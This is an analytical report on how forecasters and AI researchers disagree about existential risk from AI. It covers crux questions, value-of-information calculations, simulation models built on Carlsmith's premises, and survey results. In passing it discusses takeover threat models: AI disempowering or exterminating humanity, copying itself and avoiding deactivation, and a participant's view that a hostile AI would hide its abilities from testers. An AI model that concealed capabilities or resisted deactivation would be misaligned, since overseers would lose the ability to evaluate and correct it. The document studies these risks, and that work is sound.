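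The groups also worried about different things. Sceptics thought the most likely bad outcome by 2100 was a miserable society created by people misusing AI, such as a global surveillance state (4%), while the concerned group thought it was AI intentionally causing extinction (12%). So their similar totals for the next thousand years are weak evidence that they agree about misalignment or disempowerment.

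### Would AI want to kill everyone, and could it?

Many sceptics thought that only a small fraction of an AI's possible goals would give it a reason to wipe people out. They thought it might be indifferent to us, or might pick up human values from the writing it learns from. Some added that violence and deception are difficult and risky, so a clever system would usually find an easier way to get what it wants.

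Stella replied that behaving like a person in training doesn't mean thinking like one, so a system could act very differently in a new situation. Stella also expected that somebody would eventually build an AI with a goal that has no natural limit, such as making as much of something as possible. An AI that is safe only because of restrictions on what it can do would probably be unable to stop that one.

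Sceptics doubted that AI could kill everyone, repeating the tournament teams' point that people in remote places would be hard to kill. Pascal, from the concerned group, imagined an AI that first spends years making itself popular and growing the economy, until very few people live in remote places. Riley thought that in a sufficiently advanced civilisation, a small laboratory might be able to cause human extinction.

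Motive and ability are hard to separate. Kim noted that a more powerful AI has less need to get rid of us, while a weaker one has more reason to try but is more likely to fail. Pascal asked whether it would matter if extermination took less than 0.1% of an AI's resources, and Flint, a sceptic, said it would. Claire, another sceptic, observed that people mostly leave ants alone but might not if they could eliminate all of them with so little effort. For both sceptics, the probability that AI would try to kill everyone depends partly on how easy it would be. Even separate estimates of misalignment and disempowerment might therefore not fully separate the two disagreements.

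Some of the disagreement may not be about any particular premise. In a call with Blake, a sceptic, Wesley tried to find the step that Blake considered unlikely. Blake thought AI might become powerful enough to cause extinction and did not know whether people would invent adequate safeguards in time, but still put the risk at about one in a thousand. The moderator suggested that Blake was allowing for countless possibilities nobody had thought of, and Blake accepted that this might be fair. Wesley asked why humans should be fine in nearly all of those possibilities.

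Wesley asks a good question, because not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect things to go well. Blake, who cited the Y2K computer bug and the "population bomb" as examples, could reply that detailed predictions of disaster have a poor record. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary had a similar argument. One suggested that the concerned group needs long arguments because it is predicting a break with history. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, whatever the reason for making them.

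### Measuring what would change people's minds

The project's main task was to find cruxes, mostly questions that would be answered by 2030. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas and turned the best into forecasting questions. The organisers then judged these questions on two measures, value of information and value of discrimination.

Value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the risk from the answer to another question. Let U be an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and let C be a possible crux. Each person gives P(U), P(C) and P(U | C), and these determine the probability of U if C doesn't happen:

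P(U) = P(C) × P(U | C) + P(not C) × P(U | not C).

Suppose the answer moves someone's estimate from p to q. If q is the right probability, the expected improvement in the accuracy of that person's forecast, on a logarithmic scale, is

KL(q, p) = q log(q/p) + (1−q) log((1−q)/(1−p)).

The value of information is the average improvement across the two answers, weighted by how likely the person thinks each answer is. A question about an event that would alarm someone has little value by this measure if that person is almost certain the event won't happen. Rosenberg and colleagues also express the value as a percentage of what the person would learn from finding out for certain whether U will happen.

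Value of discrimination is the disagreement between two people now minus the disagreement they should expect once they know the answer to C. The disagreement between two estimates, a and b, is defined as KL(a, b) + KL(b, a), which equals the difference between the probabilities multiplied by the difference between their log-odds. A positive value means the answer should bring the two people closer together, and a negative value means it should move them further apart.

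By this measure, the best question was whether METR or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside a controlled setting. METR, then called ARC Evals, tests AI systems for dangerous autonomous capabilities like these. The question was the most promising crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant.

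The authors illustrate the calculation with Blake and Yael, a concerned participant. Blake and Yael were the median pair by the percentage of disagreement that this question would remove.

| | Blake's risk estimate | Yael's risk estimate | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If the answer is yes | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If the answer is no | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

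Blake gave a yes a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%. Averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 22.2%. With a yes weighted at 22.2% and a no at 77.8%, their disagreement falls by 5.35% on the logarithmic measure. Rosenberg and colleagues report this as a fall from 22.7 points to 21.48, but averaging the gaps in the table directly gives 21.67. The published figure seems to come from taking 5.35% off 22.7 points, although the percentage refers to the logarithmic measure. The error is small and doesn't affect the conclusion.

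The answer is more likely to be no, which would make Yael less worried and leave Blake's view almost unchanged. A yes would widen the gap between them in percentage points. According to original calculations from their forecasts, the question has about 1.4% of the value of an infallible oracle for Yael and about 0.01% for Blake.

Other participants would react much more strongly. A yes would raise the estimate of Kim, a sceptic, from 0.02% to 5%, but lower that of Ume, a concerned participant, from 60% to 3%. Ume reasoned that a hostile AI with these abilities would probably hide them or use them, so one that showed them to testers would probably be safe.

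### The two groups' cruxes

Before answering these questions, the median sceptic put the risk at 0.1% and the median concerned participant put it at 25%. For some of the possible cruxes, the table shows how likely each group thought the crux was, and the group's median risk estimate if it happened.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
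|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts agree on a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Major powers fight a declared war for at least a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median for AI extinction reaches 5% | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Superforecasters expect technology that could cause extinction by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
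| AI changes or heavily influences an election result on its own | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 20% |
| Evaluators find dangerous autonomous capabilities | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |

The most informative questions for the concerned group were mostly about alignment. Solving alignment would cut that group's median risk estimate from 25% to 2%, while the sceptics' median would stay at 0.1%. Questions about deadly technology and about AI actually doing harm were more informative for the sceptics. This is some of the best evidence in the study that misalignment mattered more to the concerned group than to the sceptics.

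A solution to alignment might fail to move the sceptics for other reasons, though. A panel chosen by the concerned group would decide whether the solution worked, and sceptics might not trust its verdict. The sceptics' survey answers also imply that people misusing AI accounted for about half of their extinction risk, compared with about 3% for the concerned group. Solving alignment would do little to reduce that half. Still, seven of the ten sceptics who answered would lower their estimates, if only slightly.

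Trust is an even bigger problem for the question of whether alignment researchers will change their minds. Riley, a concerned participant, would go from 30% to 15% if they did and to about 34% if they didn't. Claire, whose estimate was 0.0000001%, would not change it either way. Both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, so Riley and Claire should expect their estimates to end up further apart.

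These conditional estimates are all shaky. In a ten-minute forecast that assumed AI would cause two increasingly serious disasters by 2030, the concerned group's median rose to 37%. When participants spent about an hour on essentially the same question, the median fell to 17% instead. Three concerned participants also lowered their estimates because of new political attention to AI, though members of their group often hadn't expected policy changes to affect their views much.

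### Where the cruxes stand in late 2026

The question about dangerous autonomous capabilities is still open. The answer will be yes only if an evaluator concludes that AI models can copy themselves, gather resources and avoid deactivation. During 2026, Anthropic, Google and Meta each disclosed that their models had broken into outside organisations' computer systems during tests. Breaking into systems could help an AI copy itself or gather resources, but it doesn't show that the AI can do any of the three. With four years to go, the sceptics' 1% forecast looks too low.

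AI appears to have already met the terms of another question. Participants forecast whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. The Riemann hypothesis is on both lists, and it was proved with AI in November 2026. The sceptics had put the probability at 20% and the concerned group at 10%.

Neither group had expected such a result in mathematics to change its estimate of the risk much. Given that result, the sceptics' median would be 0.12% and the concerned group's 20%. AI's progress in mathematics is evidence about how soon it will surpass people, but the two groups disagreed more about what AI would do after that.

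### Looking for better questions

For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters to look for more informative questions. Each interviewee named events that would substantially change their estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 and were at least 10% likely, in some cases only if an earlier event had happened. The researchers turned these events into 75 forecasting questions, and eight superforecasters supplied the probabilities needed to calculate each question's value.

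The five best questions are listed below. Each percentage is the share of an infallible oracle's value that the question would provide on average. The matches to Carlsmith's premises are approximate and were not part of the study.

| Question | Share of maximum value | Closest premise |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% | High-impact failure and disempowerment |
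| AI systems take away many people's rights or property | 3.55% | Disempowerment |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% | Timelines and incentives |
| Developers have to disable an AI that seeks power | 1.59% | Misalignment |
| Pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | Disempowerment |

The question about rights and property sets concrete thresholds. For example, the answer would be yes if AI systems in a country stopped at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election by 2030. This would be an early, partial version of the disempowerment in Carlsmith's premise.

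As in the 2023 project, superforecasters tended to learn more from questions about actual harm, while experts also valued questions about whether anyone had managed to align advanced AI. McCaslin and colleagues consider this weak evidence because the samples were small. Also, all the experts were highly concerned about AI and the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could reflect their expertise or their existing views.

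Value of information also measures one person's uncertainty, not disagreement between people. A superforecaster may learn a lot from the answer to a question about mass deaths even if everyone else gives the same probabilities. The high scores for questions about harm and disempowerment show where these eight forecasters thought evidence could change their minds, but they don't show where the forecasters disagreed with the experts.

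## What do risk models built on these estimates say drives the result?

In a simulation based on new answers, from a 2022 survey of 42 people, disempowerment affects the result more than alignment does. The other model, from the Modeling Transformative AI Risk project, reuses the answers of Carlsmith's reviewers, so it isn't independent evidence about which premise divides people most. Both models treat a person's answers to different premises as unrelated, and this assumption can change how the premises rank.

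### A map without numbers

The Modeling Transformative AI Risk project aimed to diagram the whole debate and then attach probabilities to it. *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022) presents the diagram, which expands an earlier one by Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah. The expanded diagram covers how AI might reach a high level of general ability, how fast it might improve after that, whether training might produce systems that pursue goals of their own, what safety research could achieve, and how humanity might lose control.

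Arrows in the diagram show where the answer to one question should affect the answer to another. For example, whether advanced AI acts as an agent affects whether it would try to modify itself or design successors. That affects how suddenly it could improve, and so how likely a catastrophe is. In Carlsmith's chain, disagreement about agency would affect at least three premises: timelines (because APS systems are agents by definition), misalignment, and disempowerment.

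The software could handle probability estimates, but this stage of the project produced none from experts, so the map shows what people disagree about but not by how much. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes how the team was preparing to ask experts for estimates. In one exercise, participants sorted cards with AI safety terms into groups and explained their choices. The team wanted to know whether experts meant the same things by these terms, since a forecast of when advanced AI will arrive is of little use if everyone defines it differently. The team had tried the exercise internally but not yet with outside experts.

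### Turning the reviewers' answers into curves

The project's 2023 model, built with modelling software called Analytica, uses Carlsmith's six premises instead of the full map. It works as follows.

1. The user picks a starting set of answers, such as Carlsmith's, one reviewer's or the median of all the reviewers.
2. For each premise, the model centres a bell curve of log-odds, as wide as the reviewers' spread, on the starting answer. Converted back to probabilities, this is a logit-normal distribution.
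3. It draws one value at random from each of the six curves and multiplies them, which gives the total of one simulated expert.
4. It repeats this many times and plots the totals.

When the simulation starts from the reviewers' medians, about half of the simulated experts' risk estimates are below 1%, and about a tenth are above 15%. The real reviewers' estimates were higher. For the nine who gave a usable number for every premise, multiplying those numbers gives a median risk of 3.5%, and two of the nine results are above 15%.

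One reason for the difference is that the model draws the answer to each premise separately. Thorstad's very low answers on misalignment and disempowerment lower only his own total, but in the simulation such answers usually go to two different experts and lower both their totals. The model also breaks up consistently pessimistic sets of answers like Kokotajlo's. Its developers accept that the answers are probably correlated, but they left the correlation out of the model.

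The simulated answers for timelines are spread almost evenly between 0% and 100%, while those for catastrophe cluster near 100%. In log-odds, an even spread has a standard deviation of 1.8, which is less disagreement than the reviewers show on misalignment, where the standard deviation is 2.5 if Thorstad is included.

The choice of curve can also produce extreme answers that no reviewer gave. A bell curve is symmetrical, so Thorstad's 0.1% for misalignment stretches it upwards as well as downwards. If we fit a bell curve to ten of the reviewers, leaving out Soares and Anonymous 2, about a third of the simulated answers for misalignment are above 80%, the highest answer any of the ten gave, and about one in seven are above 95%.

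### Which premise matters most in the Analytica model?

An importance analysis would show how much each premise contributes to the spread of the totals. The developers' walkthrough of the model doesn't include one, but we can approximate it from the reviewers' answers. If answers to different premises are unrelated, each premise's share of the variance is the variance of its logged answers divided by the sum of all six variances. The table compares these shares with those we get by keeping each reviewer's answers together. All the shares are original calculations, and columns may not add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

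| Premise | Treated as unrelated, nine reviewers | Treated as unrelated, without Thorstad | Kept together, without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 2% | 15% | 20% |
| Incentives | 3% | 4% | 2% |
| Misalignment | 56% | 22% | 25% |
| High-impact failure | 6% | 36% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 32% | 21% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 1% | 4% | 11% |

Misalignment ranks first when Thorstad is included, as it did in the reviewers' real totals. Without him, high-impact failure ranks first by a wide margin, even though it explains only 17% of the variation between the real totals. The change is mostly due to Anonymous 1, who gave a very low answer on high-impact failure but high ones on misalignment and disempowerment. The high answers partly offset the low one in Anonymous 1's own total, but the low one counts in full once the model separates them.

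So even a perfect importance analysis of this model could identify a premise that doesn't explain why the reviewers disagree about the total. Analyzing their answers directly is a better way to explain the disagreement.

The model also lets users include general reasons to be more or less worried, such as the comparison with a smarter species or the poor record of past predictions about technology. Most of these, like Blake's general doubts in the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up, aren't specific to any one premise.

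One of the general reasons is that people who warn of a disaster often underestimate how hard others will work to prevent it, which the model's developers call sleepwalk bias. If this applies to AI, estimates of high-impact failure and disempowerment are probably too high. It has less bearing on whether alignment is difficult.

### A survey with new answers

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022) includes new survey answers. Its pseudonymous author, Froolow, who has a background in health economics, looked for step-by-step models with probabilities and found only Carlsmith's report and ten reviews of it. Froolow then surveyed readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and two online forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Of the 42 respondents, 14 described themselves as at least marginally expert. Worry about AI is common in all three places, so the respondents don't represent researchers or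 the public.

Froolow was entering a contest run by the FTX Future Fund, which wanted to know how likely a catastrophe would be if AGI were invented. The survey's risk questions therefore assume that AGI exists, and they have no 2070 deadline. As a result, disagreement about whether or when AGI would arrive couldn't affect the respondents' total risk estimates.

The survey also added a step to Carlsmith's chain, that nobody deliberately gives AGI a catastrophic task. This step was meant to separate AI that escapes human control from AI that people misuse.

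| Step | Average, all 42 | Average, 14 experts | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong incentives to build and use AGI | 97.2% | 95.1% | −5% |
| Alignment is much harder | 72.8% | 75.6% | 8% |
| Nobody deliberately gives it a catastrophic task | 62.5% | 69.3% | 23% |
| It meets situations that let it do great damage | 85.1% | 85.9% | 2% |
| It permanently disempowers humanity | 57.0% | 75.9% | 62% |
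| This is an existential catastrophe | 87.2% | 91.1% | 10% |
| All six multiplied | 18.7% | 29.6% | – |

Each average is the mean of the respondents' log-odds, converted back to a probability. The last column, calculated for this report, shows how much each step contributes to the gap between the logarithms of the two products.

Disempowerment accounts for more than half of the gap, and alignment for less than a tenth. The column for all 42 includes the experts, which makes the two groups look more alike than they are. Removing the experts from the averages leaves the 28 non-experts at roughly 71% for alignment and 46% for disempowerment. Froolow concluded that there was no point in trying to convince non-experts that alignment would be difficult, because they already agreed. They differed from the experts mainly on whether people could contain a misaligned system.

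The groups are small, and people who believe that AI would be hard to contain may be more likely to study it and call themselves experts. Froolow also found that respondents had different ideas of what "alignment" meant, so the close match between the groups' averages on alignment may hide some disagreement.

### Does alignment separate safe worlds from dangerous ones?

The averages don't show how much individuals differed, so Froolow also ran a simulation. The method comes from a 2018 paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humanity has found no sign of alien civilisations. For each of the six steps, the simulation picks one respondent's answer at random, so the alignment answer might come from one person and the disempowerment answer from another. It then multiplies the six answers to get the risk in one hypothetical world, and repeats the whole process 5,000 times.

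About half of these worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. Froolow called worlds below 3% "safe" and those above 35% "dangerous", then looked for the steps where the two kinds differed most.

The summary of *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* describes the difficulty of alignment as the best early way to tell low-risk worlds from high-risk ones. But the results section ranks two other steps as more informative, namely whether somebody deliberately gives AI a catastrophic task and whether AI goes on to disempower humanity. Froolow set the first aside because a world in which people use AI to kill everyone is not safe, and concluded that asking about disempowerment would teach us more than asking about any other single step.

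Almost none of the dangerous worlds had a probability of 20% or less for the alignment step, while many of the safe ones did. This is weak evidence that alignment drives the result, because something similar has to be true of every step. A product of probabilities can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a world with a risk above 35% can't have any step below 35%.

A low answer on alignment doesn't guarantee a safe world either. If we lower alignment to 20% and leave the other five steps at their averages, the risk is still 5.1%. To bring it below 3%, alignment would have to fall to about 12%, or disempowerment to about 9%. Low answers on these two steps therefore have about the same effect, and how often respondents gave them matters more.

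Froolow reran the simulation without the most extreme answers and reported that, with the lowest tenth removed for each step, disempowerment was the only step on which answers still differed by a factor of ten or more. This is the best evidence in the survey that people disagreed most about disempowerment. It also fits the Good Judgment panel, where the middle half of the answers had the widest ratio spread on disempowerment.

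Froolow overstates how much we could learn from the disempowerment step alone. Froolow writes that if people had about a 60% or better chance of containing a hostile AI, we would very likely be living in a safe world. But a 60% chance of containment leaves a 40% chance of disempowerment. With average answers to the other steps, the total risk would be about 13%, more than four times Froolow's limit for a safe world.

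### What mixing the answers does

Ten of the 42 respondents (24%) gave at least one answer below 10%. They gave 19 such answers in total, ten of which came from three people. The simulation spreads these answers across many different worlds. Assuming that nobody skipped a question, about 38% of the simulated worlds contain at least one answer below 10%, so low-risk worlds look more common than low-risk opinions were in the survey.

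As a check, Froolow multiplied each person's own answers together. The simple mean of these products was 17.3%, compared with about 9.6% in the simulation. The difference suggests that people who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others, though missing answers may explain part of it.

The correlations mostly involved alignment, which strengthens the case for it over disempowerment. If people who expected alignment to be hard also gave high answers to other questions, alignment would explain more of the variation in their real totals than in the simulated ones. Froolow didn't report variance shares for the 42 respondents, which would help to settle this. Disempowerment's lead in the survey is therefore less certain than it appears in the simulation.

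Froolow also repeated the simulation in three other ways:

- with only the 14 experts;
- with the answers of Carlsmith and his reviewers, after multiplying their odds by 1.5 and assuming that AGI exists;
- with some of the steps merged, leaving four.

All three versions still produced many low-risk worlds and a few very dangerous ones, which supports Froolow's main argument about the shape of the distribution. But they weren't designed to test which step matters most. The second version couldn't have changed the ranking by log-odds, because multiplying everybody's odds by 1.5 adds about 0.4 to everyone's log-odds and leaves the distances between people the same.

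### Why the choice of average matters

Froolow summarised both the survey answers and the simulated worlds by averaging log-odds. For the simulated worlds, this average, called the geometric mean of odds, gave a risk of 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean was 9.65%. Readers argued at length about which figure to use, and the choice also affects what it means for a premise to drive the result.

Suppose everyone gives the first of two steps a 10% probability. Half then give the second step 1%, and the other half give it 99%. Multiplying the two steps gives totals of 0.1% and 9.9%. The arithmetic mean of these totals is 5%, while the geometric mean of odds is about 1%. If everyone had given the second step 50% instead, both averages would be 5%. Disagreement about the second step therefore reduces the geometric mean by a factor of about five and has no effect on the arithmetic mean.

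The reason is a rule about the average of a product. If E stands for the arithmetic mean, and x and y are the answers to two steps, then

E(xy) = E(x) × E(y) + Cov(x, y).

The simulation picks the answers independently, so their covariance is zero and the arithmetic mean of the risk depends only on the average answer to each step. If all of Froolow's respondents had given those average answers, the simulation would still have produced a mean of about 9.65%.

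The premise with the most disagreement can drive the geometric mean, because very low answers pull that mean down sharply. The premise has no special influence on the arithmetic mean. The Analytica model shows the same effect. As its developers added more uncertainty around Carlsmith's original answers, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the mean hardly changed.

The critics were right to prefer the arithmetic mean for deciding how to bet. If a coin toss decides whether we face a 1% risk or a 49% risk, the chance of disaster is 25%, but the geometric mean would put it below 10%. The case for the geometric mean is stronger when combining several people's forecasts of the same event. The spread of the answers, rather than either average, measures how much people disagree about a premise, and it is the same whichever average one prefers.

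### What happens when the structure changes

In a second essay for a later contest, run by Open Philanthropy, Froolow argued that people had put a lot of effort into refining the probabilities in Carlsmith's model and very little into questioning its structure. In particular, a chain of premises doesn't show when events happen. Their order matters because if researchers solve alignment before a misaligned AI takes over, the takeover never happens.

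The new model simulates which of three outcomes happens first: an AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, researchers solve alignment so completely that this risk disappears, or some other disaster, such as a nuclear war, occurs. Froolow drew the dates at random from the answers to the same survey, ran the model thousands of times and counted how often each outcome came first. Froolow kept the probabilities of the individual steps fixed at their averages so that any change in the result would come from the new structure.

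The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, or by about a third. Comparing only the median dates would have hidden this effect, because the median respondent expected a catastrophe in the mid-2050s and a solution to alignment in 2060. But about a fifth of the respondents expected the solution first, and the race gives some weight to their forecasts. Not all of the reduction is good news, because in some of the runs another disaster happened before an AI catastrophe could.

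Timelines matter again in this model, even though it still assumes that AGI arrives by 2070. The risk is roughly half as high if AGI arrives in 2070 instead of 2024, because researchers have longer to solve alignment. Carlsmith's structure, by contrast, treats timelines and misalignment as separate factors. In this model, two people could agree on how hard alignment is and still disagree about whether researchers will solve it in time, because they expect AGI at different dates.

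The size of this effect depends on how the model defines success. Froolow treated alignment as a single breakthrough that removes the whole risk, and admitted that this was probably unrealistic. The estimated risk fell further in a rougher version that also counted it as a success if people developed a reliable test for misaligned AI before giving such systems access to anything dangerous. Froolow guessed that modelling more carefully how alignment might happen in stages could halve the estimate again.

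Researchers have not yet agreed on how to structure risk models. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, includes among its open questions which architecture to use, how detailed a model should be, and whether to combine several models.

In the race, moving the arrival of AGI by almost half a century changed the risk by a factor of about two. The survey's answers on disempowerment, even without the lowest tenth, differed enough to change the total in a chain of premises by a factor of at least ten. The race therefore doesn't show that people disagree more about timelines than about disempowerment.

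## What do surveys of AI researchers show about each premise?

AI researchers disagree widely about when human-level AI will arrive, how hard it will be to align and how likely it is to end in disaster. Surveys can't show which disagreement is widest, because the questions use different scales and often go to different people. Risk estimates in these surveys vary a lot even when everyone assumes that human-level AI will exist. Forecasts of its arrival have moved earlier since 2022, and the median expert and the median superforecaster now give similar dates. There is no good evidence that individual experts have moved closer together on either timing or risk.

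### The newest forecasts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same people every few weeks or months, so it can track how their opinions change. Not all of its experts are AI researchers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) lists 277 experts who answered in August and September 2025: 63 computer scientists, 57 people from industry, 60 economists and 97 researchers at policy think tanks. Because this is a standing panel, its turnout isn't comparable to the response rate of a one-off survey.

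In April and May 2026, the panel forecast the probability that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year this would happen if it did. AGI meant a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* gives a median probability of 80% for both experts and superforecasters. If it happens, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

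The experts also gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The gap between these dates reflects how unsure the typical expert is, so it doesn't measure how much the experts disagree.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that, across all questions, roughly half of the total variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median forecast that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 was 60%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 30% to 81%. That is a log-odds gap of 2.3, which lies between the Good Judgment panel's gaps for misalignment (1.3) and disempowerment (3.7).

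The panel forecast catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median probabilities, under two scenarios, that AI will cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work.

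| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 |

These medians give a rough limit on how much timelines could matter. If two people accepted them, but one was certain of slow progress and the other of rapid progress, their estimates for 2100 would differ by a factor of five. People who are less certain would differ by much less. For example, if slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance would estimate 3.6%, and someone who gave it a 40% chance would estimate 5.2%.

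Optimists and pessimists agreed in their written explanations that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a catastrophe would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules first. In Carlsmith's terms, this disagreement is about what happens after deployment.

### All tasks or all occupations?

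The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley that wrote to people who had recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports on 738 responses from 2022 (a 17% response rate) and 2,778 from 2023 (15%). The 2023 invitations offered $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views about risk.

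Both surveys asked about human-level AI in two ways. One version asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the other asked when machines could be built to do the same for every occupation. Both versions told respondents to consider what is feasible and ignore how quickly anyone would adopt it. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for all occupations until 2116.

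The 69-year difference is odd, because occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers differ. One possible reason is that people asked about occupations had to forecast the automation of particular jobs, such as surgeon, before they answered. Another is that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

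The combined dates also hide most of the disagreement. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalysed the individual answers from 2023. In this table, 15% of respondents answered at or below the low figure and 15% answered at or above the high figure.

| Question | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance, all tasks | 7 | 20 | 50 |
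| Years until a 50% chance, all occupations | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance within 20 years, all tasks | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 20 years, all occupations | 0% | 2% | 30% |

On the question about all tasks within 20 years, the answers of fairly sceptical and fairly confident researchers are 4.3 apart in log-odds. Changing the wording from tasks to occupations moves the median answer by 3.0, more than two-thirds of that gap.

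The wording of the timeline questions also affected the forecasts. Half of the respondents gave the years by which they expected a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of each milestone. The other half gave the chance of reaching it within a set number of years. The 50% date for the automation of all tasks was 17 years away with the first method and 34 with the second.

Adamczewski merged all these versions into one estimate. The median expert gave full automation a 20% chance of being feasible by 2048, but the middle half of the experts' answers ranged from 1% to 60%, a log-odds gap of 5.0. Opinion was most polarised on occupations. For 2080 or 2100, one large group thought full automation almost impossible and another thought it almost certain, a sharper split than any in the answers about tasks.

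This is a lot of disagreement, but it is about a more demanding milestone than Carlsmith's. APS systems could exist long before machines can do every job, so someone who expects full automation in 2150 might still agree with Carlsmith about APS systems by 2070.

### Is alignment a hard problem?

The AI Impacts surveys used verbal scales to measure views on alignment. Respondents read a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give you "exactly what you ask for, not what you want". They then rated how important this problem is, how hard it is compared with other problems in AI, and how valuable it is to work on today.

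In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 54% of respondents called the alignment problem very important or among the most important in the field. Fifty-seven percent thought it was harder or much harder than other AI problems, and the other 43% thought it was about as hard or easier. Ratings of its importance and difficulty were both higher than in 2016. Respondents generally didn't think working on it today was more valuable than working on other problems.

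These answers show disagreement about alignment, but they can't be converted into probabilities for Carlsmith's misalignment premise, which involves a different comparison. Someone could think alignment is much harder than, say, image recognition and still expect engineers to solve it before they release anything dangerous.

Another question was more relevant to power-seeking. About 650 people judged how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to attain power was the only trait with a median answer below "even chance". Respondents disagreed about this trait too, and Grace and colleagues note that it was the most sinister on the list. The question doesn't measure how hard such behaviour would be to prevent, since a single careless developer would be enough for some leading system to have the trait.

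### How likely is an extremely bad outcome?

The AI Impacts surveys also asked respondents to assume that machines will eventually be able to do every task, and to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In 2023, respondents gave this outcome a median probability of 5% and a mean of 9%. About 42% put it below 5%, while 38% put it at 10% or higher.

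Respondents also received one of three more direct questions, chosen at random.

| What the question asked about | Answers in 2023 | Median | Share answering 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| AI advances causing it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

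Losing control of AI is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet it has the higher median estimate. No respondent contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version of the question. Perhaps naming a specific cause made the disaster easier to imagine. The difference between the medians doesn't measure how much of the risk respondents attribute to loss of control.

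Answers vary much more with who is asked than with these changes in wording. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered a slightly altered version of the first question. Their median answer before the event was in the 40–60% range.

Some newer surveys use a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In a study described by the University of Queensland (2026), experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to have catastrophic outcomes within five years if nobody acts to reduce them. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. The financial threshold is a tenth of the one in Carlsmith's high-impact failure premise, and all of these outcomes are far less severe than human extinction.

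### Do people who expect AI sooner also fear it more?

A survey can rank the premises only if the same people give probabilities for all of them. The AI Impacts surveys divided their questions among respondents to keep each questionnaire short. In 2023, 1,714 people gave usable answers about automating all tasks and 774 about automating all occupations. The survey had no question about whether humanity could regain control after a major AI failure.

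Everyone who answered the question about long-run outcomes was assuming that human-level AI would exist, so doubts about whether it is possible can't explain why some put an extremely bad outcome below 5% and others at 10% or more. Disagreement about when it will arrive could still matter, because someone who expects human-level AI in 2100 may think that researchers have plenty of time to make it safe.

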